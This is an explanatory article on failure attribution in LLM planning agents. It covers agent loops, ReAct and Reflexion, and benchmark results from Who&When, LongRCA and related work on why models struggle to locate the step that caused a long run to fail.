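# Failure attribution in LLM planning agents: why a planner struggles to find its own mistakes in a long history

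## The planning loop and the search for a failure's cause

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps. The model reads the task, picks an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and picks the next action. The planner is the part of the system that decides what to do next and revises the plan, and the executor is the part that carries out the steps. In a single-agent system one model does both jobs, while in larger systems several models divide them. Each run produces a trajectory, the full ordered sequence of actions, observations and reasoning.

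Failure attribution is the problem of working out which step caused a run to fail, usually with the trajectory as the main evidence. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, defines it as a function that takes the system's configuration, the user's request and the complete trajectory of a failed run, and returns the agent at fault and the step where the failure began. Developers have mostly done this by hand after the run. A planner that is supposed to recover from its own mistakes has to do it during the run, and much of what it has to read is its own earlier output.

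*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of long failed runs with human labels for their causes, includes a run in which a user wanted a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. Several agents shared the work, including a lodging agent, a planner, a verifier and a manager. About a third of the way in, the lodging agent wrote down nightly room prices as if they were totals for two nights. The run continued for roughly another 150 steps, with repeated checks and one correction to the budget, but the agents never fixed the room price.

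### One turn of the loop

Current agents run on a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a description of the sandbox and its permissions, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the model's reasoning, the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and calls the model again.

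Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes the same cycle and gives a short example. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, then edits the source and reruns the tests. They pass, and the model reports back. Anthropic counts four turns in this example, defining a turn as one round trip between model and tools, whereas Bolin uses "turn" for the whole stretch from request to final answer. By the fourth turn, the prompt holds the original request, every tool call and every result.

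Bolin points out that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. To preserve this prefix when the working folder or permissions change during a run, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the outdated one in place. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, enough to fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version at a set threshold, a step known as compaction. Until then, mistaken entries stay in the history along with correct ones.

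*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact notation for the planning loop. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation and action so far. Its policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action given that context. The formula does not include the state of the world, so files, database rows and the positions of objects influence the next action only through observations of them that have reached the context.

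The record, which is what the agent sees of the run so far, can differ from the world state, which is what is actually true in the environment. In the travel run, the two diverged within a single output. At step 72, an accommodation search returned prices for several properties without giving the unit. Prices are per night in TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task. The lodging agent then issued five tool calls at once, steps 73 to 77, each saving one candidate to a blackboard, a store for notes. Step 73 saved a property called Clean 1br at "$483 for 2 nights", and step 74 saved Lefferts Garden 1 bedroom at "$317 for 2 nights". At steps 78 and 79, the system confirmed that both notes were stored.

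The confirmation was accurate about the notes but was not evidence about the room price. After it, the record contained a total that looked definite, and later steps could use that total without going back to the ambiguous search result. In Anthropic's example, the second test run adds new evidence about the files to the record, but nothing in the travel run did the same for the room price.

### ReAct and Reflexion

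In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, which adds free-form language to the model's set of possible actions. At a given step, the model can write a thought instead of acting on the environment. The thought returns no observation, but it joins the context, where later steps can use it. The model might use a thought to split the goal into parts, note what it has found, or revise the plan after a setback. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained with imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and by 10 on WebShop (online shopping). *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced the gains to the similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, but builders of agents kept the format.

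The record now mixes text from the environment with text the model wrote. This matters for failure attribution because the next action depends on both. A person reading the trace can usually tell them apart, which Yao and colleagues count as one of the design's advantages. But the loop doesn't check the model's thoughts, so writing down a false belief doesn't produce an error message the way a failed action on a closed drawer can. Yao and colleagues also reported a frequent failure in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

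A year later, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model explain its own failures. An actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory, which an evaluator scores, often only as pass or fail. A self-reflection model then reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The program saves that text, resets the environment, and lets the actor try again with the text in its context. It usually keeps only the last one to three reflections so that the prompt doesn't grow too long. With ReAct as the actor and a dozen trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, whereas the same agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trial. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a new implementation that keeps at most three reflections.

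Reflection is the difficult part. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that to write a useful reflection, the model needs a good understanding of where it made its mistakes, which they identify with the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning. That problem is to work out which actions in a long sequence led to the single score at the end. Ideally, they write, the model infers that action aᵢ led to the wrong actions aᵢ₊₁ and aᵢ₊₂, and names a better action to take at step i next time.

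Detection (noticing that something failed) is a separate task from localization (finding where) and diagnosis (explaining why). Detection can be very simple. One of Reflexion's detectors on ALFWorld was a hand-written rule that triggered a reflection if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Such a rule can catch a stalled run, but it doesn't show where or why the run failed, and Reflexion left the model to work that out.

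An example that Shinn and colleagues print in full shows how loosely these can be connected. The agent, asked to examine a mug with a desk lamp, went to desk 1, where the observation listed both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 to look for a lamp. Desk 2 had none, but the agent wrote that it had found one. Its two attempts to use the lamp failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that its mistake was the order of its search, and that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also mentioned in passing that the lamp was on desk 1.

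On the second trial the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, used the lamp, and succeeded. It followed the same order as before, mug first and lamp second, so the stated diagnosis was wrong or at least irrelevant. The retry most likely worked because the reflection included the lamp's location. Shinn and colleagues present the case as one where the agent recognized its error, but a successful retry is weak evidence that the agent's explanation was correct.

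The reset also makes Reflexion's problem easier than the one many planners face. Each trial starts from a clean environment, and only the reflections carry over. An agent halfway through a long job has to find its mistake while the mistake is still in its context and the consequences are still in the files.

### Which step counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark, give a formal definition. Let Z(τ) = 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a failed trajectory and a step t at which agent i made a mistake, and replace the action aₜ with a correct one. Everything before t stays as it was, and the later actions change to fit the correction. Call the new trajectory τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

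Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

in other words if fixing it turns failure into success. A run can contain several such errors, and the definition then picks the one with the smallest t.

This is a claim about a run that never took place, and the three experts who labelled Who&When judged it by reading the logs. The definition also depends heavily on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues have the later actions adjusted "to ensure correctness", and if everything afterwards goes right, fixing almost any early slip will produce a success, even if the agent later repaired that slip itself. Zhang, Feng and colleagues explicitly exclude repaired slips by defining the root step as the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired when the run ends. Other benchmarks use different definitions. One that Zhang, Feng and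 colleagues list marks the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, which need not be the step that introduced the error.

The rest of the travel run shows what the definition excludes. At step 83 the lodging agent compared its candidates, recommended Lefferts, and calculated from the $317 figure that $172 remained. At step 86 the planner divided the $172 between food and activities. Both steps only pass on the wrong total. If the planner had told the lodging agent to read the prices as two-night totals, that instruction would be the root, and the lodging agent would be the one passing on the error. The verifier then approved the budget and, after a change to the transport, rechecked the lodging with the same two-night reading. Under LongRCA's rules, a missed check may help explain why an error survived, but the root is still the step that introduced the error.

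During finalization, the manager did catch a budget error. It corrected the allocation for food and activities from $357 to $257 and left the lodging total at $317. The $100 error was not the root cause of the failure, because the manager fixed it. But it is easy to see in the log, so someone skimming for budget problems might well stop there.

The first visible symptom is harder to identify because the run barely shows one. The final itinerary, at step 220, lists Lefferts for both nights but gives no lodging price. To find the problem, a reader has to add up the flights ($341 + $255 = $596), find the $317 lodging price earlier in the run, know that TravelPlanner's prices are nightly, and double it to $634. The total is then $1,230, which is over budget before any food or local transport. With the misread price, the same items total $913 and appear to fit comfortably within the budget. Qi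 and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a failure often becomes visible at a different point from where it originates. Here it arguably becomes visible only in the later analysis, outside the run.

Even so, the label is less precise than a single step number makes it look. The annotators marked step 73, but the property the agents chose is noted at step 74, and the log contains no proof that the first note led to the second. Correcting step 73 alone would leave the Lefferts price wrong. The label makes sense if the five notes, all made in one output, count as a single mistake that starts at the first note. A method that answered "74" would still be wrong under exact matching.

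The evaluator's recorded result for this run lists commonsense failures, which an itinerary can have for many reasons. The evaluator never ran the budget test, and people found the overspend when they studied the log afterwards. Under the formal definition, an error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, but we can't tell from the log whether a correct room price would have done so. The annotators' choice of step 73 is a reasonable human judgement, and when a benchmark reports that a method found the decisive error, it has measured the method's agreement with judgements of this kind.

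## How often models find the step that caused a failure

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models pick the step that annotators labeled as the cause of a failure. On long runs, current models that read the complete log pick that step in fewer than one case in five. The score also depends on how long the logs are and where in a run the labeled steps tend to fall, and these factors can change it by more than switching models does.

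### The first measurements

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Jin, Wang and colleagues report in *ReCast* (2026) that 126 of the runs came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for every question, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a fixed team with hand-designed roles. The tasks were research questions and time-consuming web errands, and all the agents used GPT-4o. Most runs were short, with a median of ten steps.

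Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave each log to a judge, a language model that names the agent and the step at fault in a finished run. They prompted it in three ways. With the all-at-once prompt, the judge gets the whole log and answers once. With step-by-step prompting, it gets the log one step at a time, answers after each step whether the mistake has just happened, and stops at the first yes. With binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with the half it chose until a single step is left.

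With GPT-4o as the judge, all-at-once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only about 9%. Step-by-step named the right agent in about 32% and the right step in 14.2%, and binary search fell between the two on both measures. These figures are averages over both groups of runs, with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt, but step accuracy differed greatly between the groups. On the CaptainAgent runs, step-by-step found the right step in 25.5% of cases when the judge had the correct answer. All-at-once stayed near 13%, below the 19% expected from random guessing on logs this short. On the Magentic-One runs, none of the three prompts exceeded 8.8%. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, leading reasoning models of the time, were also too inaccurate for practical use.

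Zhang, Yin and colleagues explain why the all-at-once judge is better at finding the agent at fault, while a judge that reads incrementally is better at finding the step. Finding the agent takes an overview of the conversation, including what each agent's work led to, and the all-at-once judge has that overview from the start. Finding the step takes close attention to a few lines, and models tend to lose such details in a long prompt. The incremental judge has less text to search when it decides whether a step is the mistake, but it has to decide before it has seen the step's consequences.

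The stopping rule adds another weakness. If the judge wrongly objects to a sound step with probability q, the chance that it gets through t sound steps without a false alarm is (1 − q)ᵗ. With q = 0.05, that is about 60% for ten steps, but only about 2% for the 73 steps before the marked error in the travel run. Real false alarms won't be independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but step-by-step reading probably loses its advantage as runs get longer.

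In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy fell for all three prompts as the logs got longer, and step accuracy was more sensitive to length than agent accuracy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined two of the prompts, using all-at-once to pick the agent and then step-by-step to search only that agent's steps. This improved step accuracy but used far more tokens.

Jin and colleagues reran two of the prompts with three models newer than GPT-4o, all from 2026 (Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna). When reading step by step, the models found the marked step in 30 to 32% of the CaptainAgent runs and in 17 to 21% of the Magentic-One runs. These rates are clearly better than GPT-4o's, especially on the harder Magentic-One runs, although the models still missed the marked step in about four out of five of those.

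### Runs of 150 steps

Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, for LongRCA Bench. The step marked as the cause comes a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps follow it in 28.4% of the runs. The failures occurred during ordinary execution on five existing task sets. Travel planning accounts for 685 of the runs (60%), and the rest come from web interaction, software repair, service tasks and terminal work.

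The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, ordered by how often each method found the exact step. All-at-once, step-by-step and binary search are the prompts from Who&When. ECHO and FALAT are newer attribution methods, and RCTA is Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Exact step (%) | Within five steps (%) | Mean distance from the marked step | Responsible role (%) |
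|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCTA | 24.1 | 37.4 | 38.6 | 51.1 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 24.7 | 50.4 | 27.5 |
| All-at-once | 7.6 | 19.9 | 55.9 | 26.2 |
| Step-by-step | 5.3 | 16.9 | 52.3 | 22.2 |
| Binary search | 3.4 | 13.3 | 61.7 | 23.0 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 12.5 | 66.6 | 19.0 |

The five existing methods identify the exact step in 2.8 to 13.2% of runs. With the same model, they reach 30.4 to 36.4% on Who&When. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how the agents divide the work.

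Exact matching also gets harder in longer runs because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a ten-step run and 0.7% of the time in a run of 145 steps, the median in LongRCA. The all-at-once method scores 7.6% on LongRCA, several times what guessing would give, whereas GPT-4o's 13% on the CaptainAgent runs was worse than guessing. The 7.6% is arguably the better result, though it is still far too low for anyone who wants to act on the answer.

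Step-by-step reading now finds the step that caused the failure less often than all-at-once reading, 5.3% of the time compared with 7.6%. Compounding false alarms would produce this reversal, but other differences between the benchmarks could also explain it.

Different papers report different scores even when the benchmark, model and prompt have the same names. In Jin and colleagues' tests, all-at-once with DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 18% across the two groups of Who&When combined. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' tests with the same model, every baseline, including all-at-once, scored at least 30.4%. Jin and colleagues left out two runs and counted only steps that a model wrote, but these choices are unlikely to explain the whole 12-point gap. The rest presumably comes from prompt wording, model settings or log formatting. The gap is as large as many of the differences between methods,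 so it is safest to compare methods within a single paper.

### Length and stronger models

Comparing runs of different lengths within LongRCA gives somewhat clearer evidence about the effect of length. All-at-once found the marked step in 21.4% of the runs with 10 to 63 steps, in 6.2% of those with 64 to 129, and in under 3% of each longer group. RCTA's accuracy fell by a smaller proportion, from 34.8% in the shortest group to between 18% and 24% in the others. But this comparison still doesn't separate length from task type. The web and service runs average fewer than 60 steps, so they probably make up most of the shortest group, while the software repair runs average 287.

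Comparing runs within one task set removes some of this confusion. On the travel tasks, all-at-once found the step in 10.1% of the shortest third of runs, measured by amount of text, and in 1.3% of the longest third. On the service tasks, it found the step in 38.9% of the shortest third and 11.1% of the longest. All six methods did worse on the longest third than on the shortest in both task sets, although the pattern was less regular for software repair and web interaction.

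Accuracy shows no such trend with the number of steps after the error. On the travel tasks, all-at-once scored 4.8% when at most 16 steps followed the step that caused the failure and 3.5% when at least 88 did, and some other methods did slightly better on the older errors. At least for travel and service tasks, the amount of text seems to predict misses better than the number of steps since the error. These are only correlations, and runs with more text may also be more confusing.

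To test stronger models, Zhang, Feng and colleagues used a sample of 200 runs, 40 from each task set. All-at-once, the simplest prompt, found the marked step in 7.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11.0% with Kimi K3, 11.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Switching from V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol thus more than doubled the score, but keeping V4-Flash and switching to RCTA raised it further, to 27.0%. The best result was 31.5%, for RCTA with Kimi K3.

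The ranking of methods changes from model to model, however. FALAT had the lowest score of the six methods with V4-Flash, at 2.5%, but the third highest with Kimi K3, at 18.0%, behind RCTA and ECHO. In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the 24 combinations of these six methods and four models found the marked step.

### Injected errors

Human labels are expensive, and one way to avoid them is to cause the failure on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and injects an error there. According to Jin and colleagues, it keeps only the runs that then fail, so each label marks an error that changed the outcome. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

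These runs average only 7.5 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When and 156 in LongRCA, though the benchmarks count steps slightly differently. Jin and colleagues tested judges on 1,251 of the text-only runs. Text-only runs average about six model-written steps, and the coding runs have only three, so random guessing scores 26%. With the all-at-once prompt, the three 2026 models scored between 21 and 33%, and two of them did no better than chance. All three scored between 60 and 64% when they read the runs step by step.

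The way the failed runs were constructed probably explains much of step-by-step judging's lead. Everything before the injected error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first step that looks wrong is usually the labelled error, and a judge that stops at the first step it flags will often be right. In natural runs, early steps may contain mistakes that the agent later fixed, which can cause a false alarm, and the real cause may look harmless when it happens, as the room price did.

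Trained detectors do better still. ReCast, which learns from the internal activations of a language model, found the injected step in 91.4% of test runs on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark. On Who&When, after training on naturally failed runs from another collection, it reached 45% on the CaptainAgent group and 33% on Magentic-One. The training data and tasks differ, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of injection alone. But a detector trained on injected errors could be relying on stylistic traces of the injection, which wouldn't help it find mistakes an agent makes on its own. The Who&When Pro score is weak evidence of how often a planner's own errors could be found in a run of 150 steps.

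### How far people agree

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labeled LongRCA's runs by reading the logs, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes per run. They could use summaries of each run to find their way through it, but had to support every label with evidence from the original record. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected labels from two or three students for each of 294 runs in the main round. Pairs of students agreed on the responsible role in 66.1% of cases and on the exact step in 40.3%.

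The two chosen steps were within five of each other in only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed, and they were more than 20 apart in 38.1% of all pairs. When the annotators blamed different roles, the median distance was 42 steps. Annotators that far apart had probably formed different accounts of what went wrong.

A method can score higher than the annotators' 40.3% agreement rate. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs whose labels stayed ambiguous or poorly supported. As a rough calculation, if each annotator independently picks the final label with probability p, and two annotators rarely pick the same wrong step, they will agree in about p² of cases. An agreement of 40.3% then gives p ≈ 0.63. On these assumptions, a graduate student with half an hour per run would score about 63%. RCTA's 24.1% is well below that, so there is plenty of room for improvement.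 A method that scored 70% might be better than the annotators or might have learned the experts' habits, and the benchmark couldn't be used to tell which.

Disputed labels don't explain the low scores, because the judges also mostly miss the steps that individual annotators chose. Zhang, Feng and colleagues rescored all six methods 10,000 times on these 294 runs, each time using the label of one randomly chosen annotator per run. All-at-once averaged 8.3%, compared with 7.8% on the experts' final labels, and RCTA scored highest every time.

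Annotators also tend to find more than one error when they are allowed to mark several. In TRAIL, a collection of agent runs whose annotators mark every error they find, 81.1% of 143 runs contain several errors, with an average of four. Exact matching gives no credit to a judge that names a real error other than the labeled one, although that answer might still help someone repair the run.

### What a blind guess would score

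A simple rule for naming the responsible role in LongRCA also scores 40.3%, by coincidence. The rule ignores the run and always names the role that annotators blamed most often in that task set, such as the lodging agent in travel planning. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the five existing methods score only between 19.0 and 27.5%. On the travel tasks, all-at-once names the right role in 7.2% of runs, compared with 25.4% for the rule.

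The comparison is a little unfair because the rule needs the label frequencies of the same runs it is scored on. But it shows that a judge can name the responsible role more than half the time without showing any skill at reading the log. In the 200-run sample, where each task set counts equally, GPT-5.6 Sol names the right role in 53.0% of cases with the all-at-once prompt, while the rule scores about 54% with the same weighting. On the service tasks, which have only two roles, the rule and RCTA both score 82.4%.

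Step labels have a similar problem, which Naagarajan and Streif examine in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). They score three rules that choose a step without using the run's contents and always pick the first, middle and last step, respectively. They credit a method only with its positional lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best of these rules.

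The correction is largest on their own corpus of customer-service agents handling airline and retail requests. Most of these agents failed by giving up early, which leaves no wrong action to label, so by convention the step where the agent gave up is labeled instead. Always naming the last step is therefore correct for 67 to 96% of runs across three sets of failures by Llama agents. A GPT-4o judge scored lower on all three sets because it tended to name an earlier step as the cause. Naagarajan and Streif replayed a larger set of 596 such failures and found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable.

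Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, named the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline failures and 5% of another. After Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the point where an agent gives up as the decisive step when the agent simply stops, it reached 85% and 31%. Its ability to read logs hadn't changed, so much of its earlier error came from using a different definition of the cause. Because many definitions are in use, some of the misses on other benchmarks may also come from such differences.

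Who&When is less lopsided, but blind rules still get some steps right. Always naming the first step scores 16% on the CaptainAgent runs, and always naming the last scores 12% on the Magentic-One runs. The best of the original prompts scored 8.8% on the Magentic-One runs, below the last-step rule. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a GPT-4o judge scored 30% on the CaptainAgent runs and 17% on the Magentic-One runs, but neither lead over the blind rules was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Several specialised systems do beat the blind rules comfortably, with published results of up to 52% on the CaptainAgent runs. Those systems have real skill at finding the step, but raw step accuracy overstates it because it includes steps a blind rule would also get right.

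### Judges on runs that succeeded

Who&When, Who&When Pro and LongRCA contain only failed runs, so they don't penalize a judge for always reporting a mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) includes a small test that mixes 47 failed runs with 10 successful ones as decoys. Judges based on GPT-6 answered "no mistake" only once on the failed runs, but they also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 decoys. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 missed failures more often, finding no mistake in 11 and 13 of the failed runs, respectively.

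The judges seldom agreed on where the error was. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often of any two distinct models, giving the same answer on 21 of the 57 runs. The three main judges, which come from different model families, all agreed on only 3. The two GPT-6 judges were more consistent across repeated passes, though this doesn't show that their answers were correct. They gave the same answer in all three passes on 15 and 19 of 20 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for o3.

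Ten decoys are too few to give a reliable rate, but a larger test had a similar result. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B to rate how likely it was that each of 660 customer-service runs had failed. It gave the maximum rating to 640 of them, including all 64 that had succeeded. The model is small, and it couldn't see the database that success in these tasks depends on. Similarly, a planner in the middle of a run often doesn't know yet whether there is a failure to explain. If it relied on a judge like this one, it would spend much of its effort repairing steps that were fine.

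## Why a long record hides the cause

The final result of a run reveals little about which step went wrong. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both results were equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely steps takes log₂ N bits, or about 7.3 for a run of 156 steps, the LongRCA average. Failure attribution also starts from a run already known to have failed, so the result adds nothing to the search. The information has to come from reading the record or from knowing where such runs usually go wrong. Knowing where they usually go wrong doesn't help much, since even certainty that the cause lies in a particular quarter of the run provides only two bits.

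Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested this gap between noticing a failure and locating it. They generated 312 runs of a workflow that updates one designated record, such as a support ticket or an order. In 216 of them, they planted a reference to the wrong record, which stays unused until a later component looks it up. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. They gave these runs to five current models in several versions, three of which kept only the kinds of fields that monitoring tools commonly store, such as event types, tool names and status. On those three versions, the models detected failures almost perfectly but named the step where the error began in at most 0.5% of the faulty runs. In about 98 to 99% of their answers, they instead named the symptom, the update to the wrong record.

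Collecting many outcomes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a model that learns to predict, from a partial run, how much reward is still to come. Training then credits or blames an action according to how the prediction changes after it. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) checked whether a conventional critic ranks actions correctly on ALFWorld and WebShop. They sampled several next actions from a partial run, continued the run several times from each, and compared the critic's ranking with the average results. The ranking was less accurate for decisions further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the most distant third.

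Some of that decline may come from the reference ranking. Early in a task, two actions may lead to success about equally often, and their order after a limited number of continuations is then mostly luck. The critic also can't see later events, while a judge reading a finished log can. A planner in the middle of a run has much the same limitation as the critic, so the result is still relevant to planners. Liu, Kai and colleagues added a second prediction, the probability that the task will eventually succeed, and improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

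### Delay and inherited errors

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the HORIZON benchmark, gives the example of a database agent that builds an intermediate table and forgets to filter out deleted rows. All the later analyses use this table, so their totals are too high. Someone checking the later queries one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each query is correct and the error is in the table.

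Errors also pass from one agent to another. At step 27 of a 162-step software repair run in LongRCA, one agent told another to create a new parser but didn't tell it to connect the parser to the function that needed its output. The annotators marked this instruction as the root cause because the second agent only followed it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that none of the five existing methods found step 27 with any of four models. RCTA, which compares a suspicious action with the instruction behind it, found the step with all four. On average across the software repair runs, the marked step comes a quarter of the way through, and another 215 steps follow it.

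The evidence is mixed on whether a mistake is harder to find when more steps follow it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with unusually complete logs from three agent systems. In the runs from one system, Magentic-One, their judge found the decisive step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. They suggest that early planning mistakes stay invisible through long cycles of exploring and replanning. But accuracy hardly changed with position in the other two systems, and LongRCA showed no consistent decline in accuracy as the number of steps after the error increased.

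A judge that tends to name the most visible symptom, as the models did in Zhu and Pu's restricted versions, could explain some of the Magentic-One pattern. It would do well on late errors without tracing anything back, because the cause and symptom are close together. The delay between them probably matters most when the symptom is much easier to see than the cause.

An early mistake can also look like the best available choice. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), using questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Each graph contained a path to the answer. They compared three ways of choosing the next link, mostly using the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B. Step-wise choice takes the link with the best immediate score, beam search keeps several high-scoring partial paths, and lookahead simulates what follows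 each link before choosing.

Step-wise choice and beam search often began with a link that scored well at once but led away from the answer. Step-wise choice, beam search and lookahead all performed about equally well when forced to start with a correct move, and all failed when forced to start with one of these misleading links. In ordinary runs, step-wise choice and beam search usually left the correct path within the first few decisions and rarely got back to it, while lookahead recovered much more often.

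Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove a worst-case result. If a step-by-step score ranks action a above action b in some state, then for any number M there is an environment in which always following the score earns nothing, while the best path earns at least M. The proof doesn't show how common such environments are, but it suggests that a judge that rates each step by how reasonable it looks may give the decisive step a good rating. The low recovery rates are harder to generalize because they come from a small model answering graph questions. Agents working on files or bookings can often undo a mistake, and sometimes do.

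### Repaired and harmless errors

Recovery helps the agent but makes the log harder to interpret. In the travel run, for example, the manager corrected a $100 budget error. A reader can rule out such an error as the cause of the failure only by finding the correction, which may be far away in the log and may not mention the original error. Before confirming that an error did cause the failure, the reader has to check that nothing later in the run corrected it.

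A judge can therefore recognize every error and still do badly. If a run contains four errors and only one lasted, a judge that spots all four but can't tell which one lasted must guess at random, and will be right 25% of the time. Longer runs give the agent more chances both to make mistakes and to repair them, so the number of repaired errors that could be mistaken for the cause probably grows with length.

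Which step gets blamed can also depend on whether an error counts as repairable. Chen and colleagues mark the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, given the agents' roles. If a verifier misses an invented fact it was supposed to catch, they blame the verifier's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under this rule, the verifier that approved the budget in the travel run could arguably be at fault, whereas LongRCA attributes the failure to the agent that wrote down the wrong price. A judge therefore has to know which agent was supposed to check what, as well as which statements were false.

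Even accurate information about later steps can make an error's origin harder to find. When Zhu and Pu hid the tool inputs and state changes from otherwise complete logs, four of the five models located the origin at least as accurately as before. Accuracy ranged from 81.2 to 100% without these fields and from 40.3 to 100% with them. In these generated runs, the hidden fields mostly described how the error spread, and the information needed to find the origin was elsewhere. In naturally occurring logs, a judge can't identify in advance which fields are safe to ignore.

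### Evidence in several places

The travel run's overspend becomes visible only when a reader combines prices from different parts of the log with a rule about nightly rates. Zhu and Pu measured how much a diagnosis can depend on combining information this way. In their setup, a judge needs the reference that a component chose, the registry showing which record it points to, and the identity of the component that chose it. Given all three and the final check's evidence, the models found the failure's origin in 86.1 to 100% of cases. Without the component identities, they found it in 5.6 to 61.8% of cases. When only the registry was missing from an otherwise complete log, they found it in 9.0 to 66.0%.

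Hiding the chosen reference reduced every model's accuracy to zero. The test's design partly explains this, because the faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong reference entered. With the reference hidden, the two logs in a pair are identical, so a method that always gives the same answer for the same log can be right about at most one of them. The models could therefore have scored up to 50%, but 98.1% of their answers named the later event in which the reference was looked up.

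In a long natural log, the relevant lines are a small part of the text. LongRCA's runs average about 182,000 characters, and its software repair runs average 450,000. This may help explain why the same models do much worse on natural failures than on generated ones. With complete logs of the generated runs, the two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found the origin in 97.2% of cases. On 218 of TraceElephant's runs, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3% of cases.

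The comparison is rough, partly because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long model inputs in the TraceElephant test. Still, the generated faults were delayed too, and two models traced nearly all of them. Current models can evidently trace a delayed error to its source when a run has one planted fault and records every link in a standard form, but natural logs rarely meet either condition.

Longer tasks may also produce failures that depend more on evidence from much earlier in the run. Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON by lengthening tasks in four areas (web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), either adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, success fell sharply beyond a length that differed by area. They conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen.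 The memory failures include cases where the agent stops following an instruction that is still in its context.

In one example, a shopping agent first restricts its search to new products and then, many pages later, puts a renewed one in the cart. Adding a product to the cart is an ordinary action, so a reader can recognize the mistake only by remembering the earlier restriction.

The sharp fall in success is better supported than the change in failure types. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 72.5% of failures to problems that arise during execution, including bad plans, misread instructions and accumulated errors, and the other 27.5% to memory failures and false assumptions. These shares combine runs of all lengths, so they can't show whether the mix of failures changes with length. A language-model judge assigned the labels, and the researchers compared it with people on only 40 runs.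 The judge agreed closely with one annotator (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and more closely than two human experts agreed with each other (κ = 0.61).

### What the log leaves out

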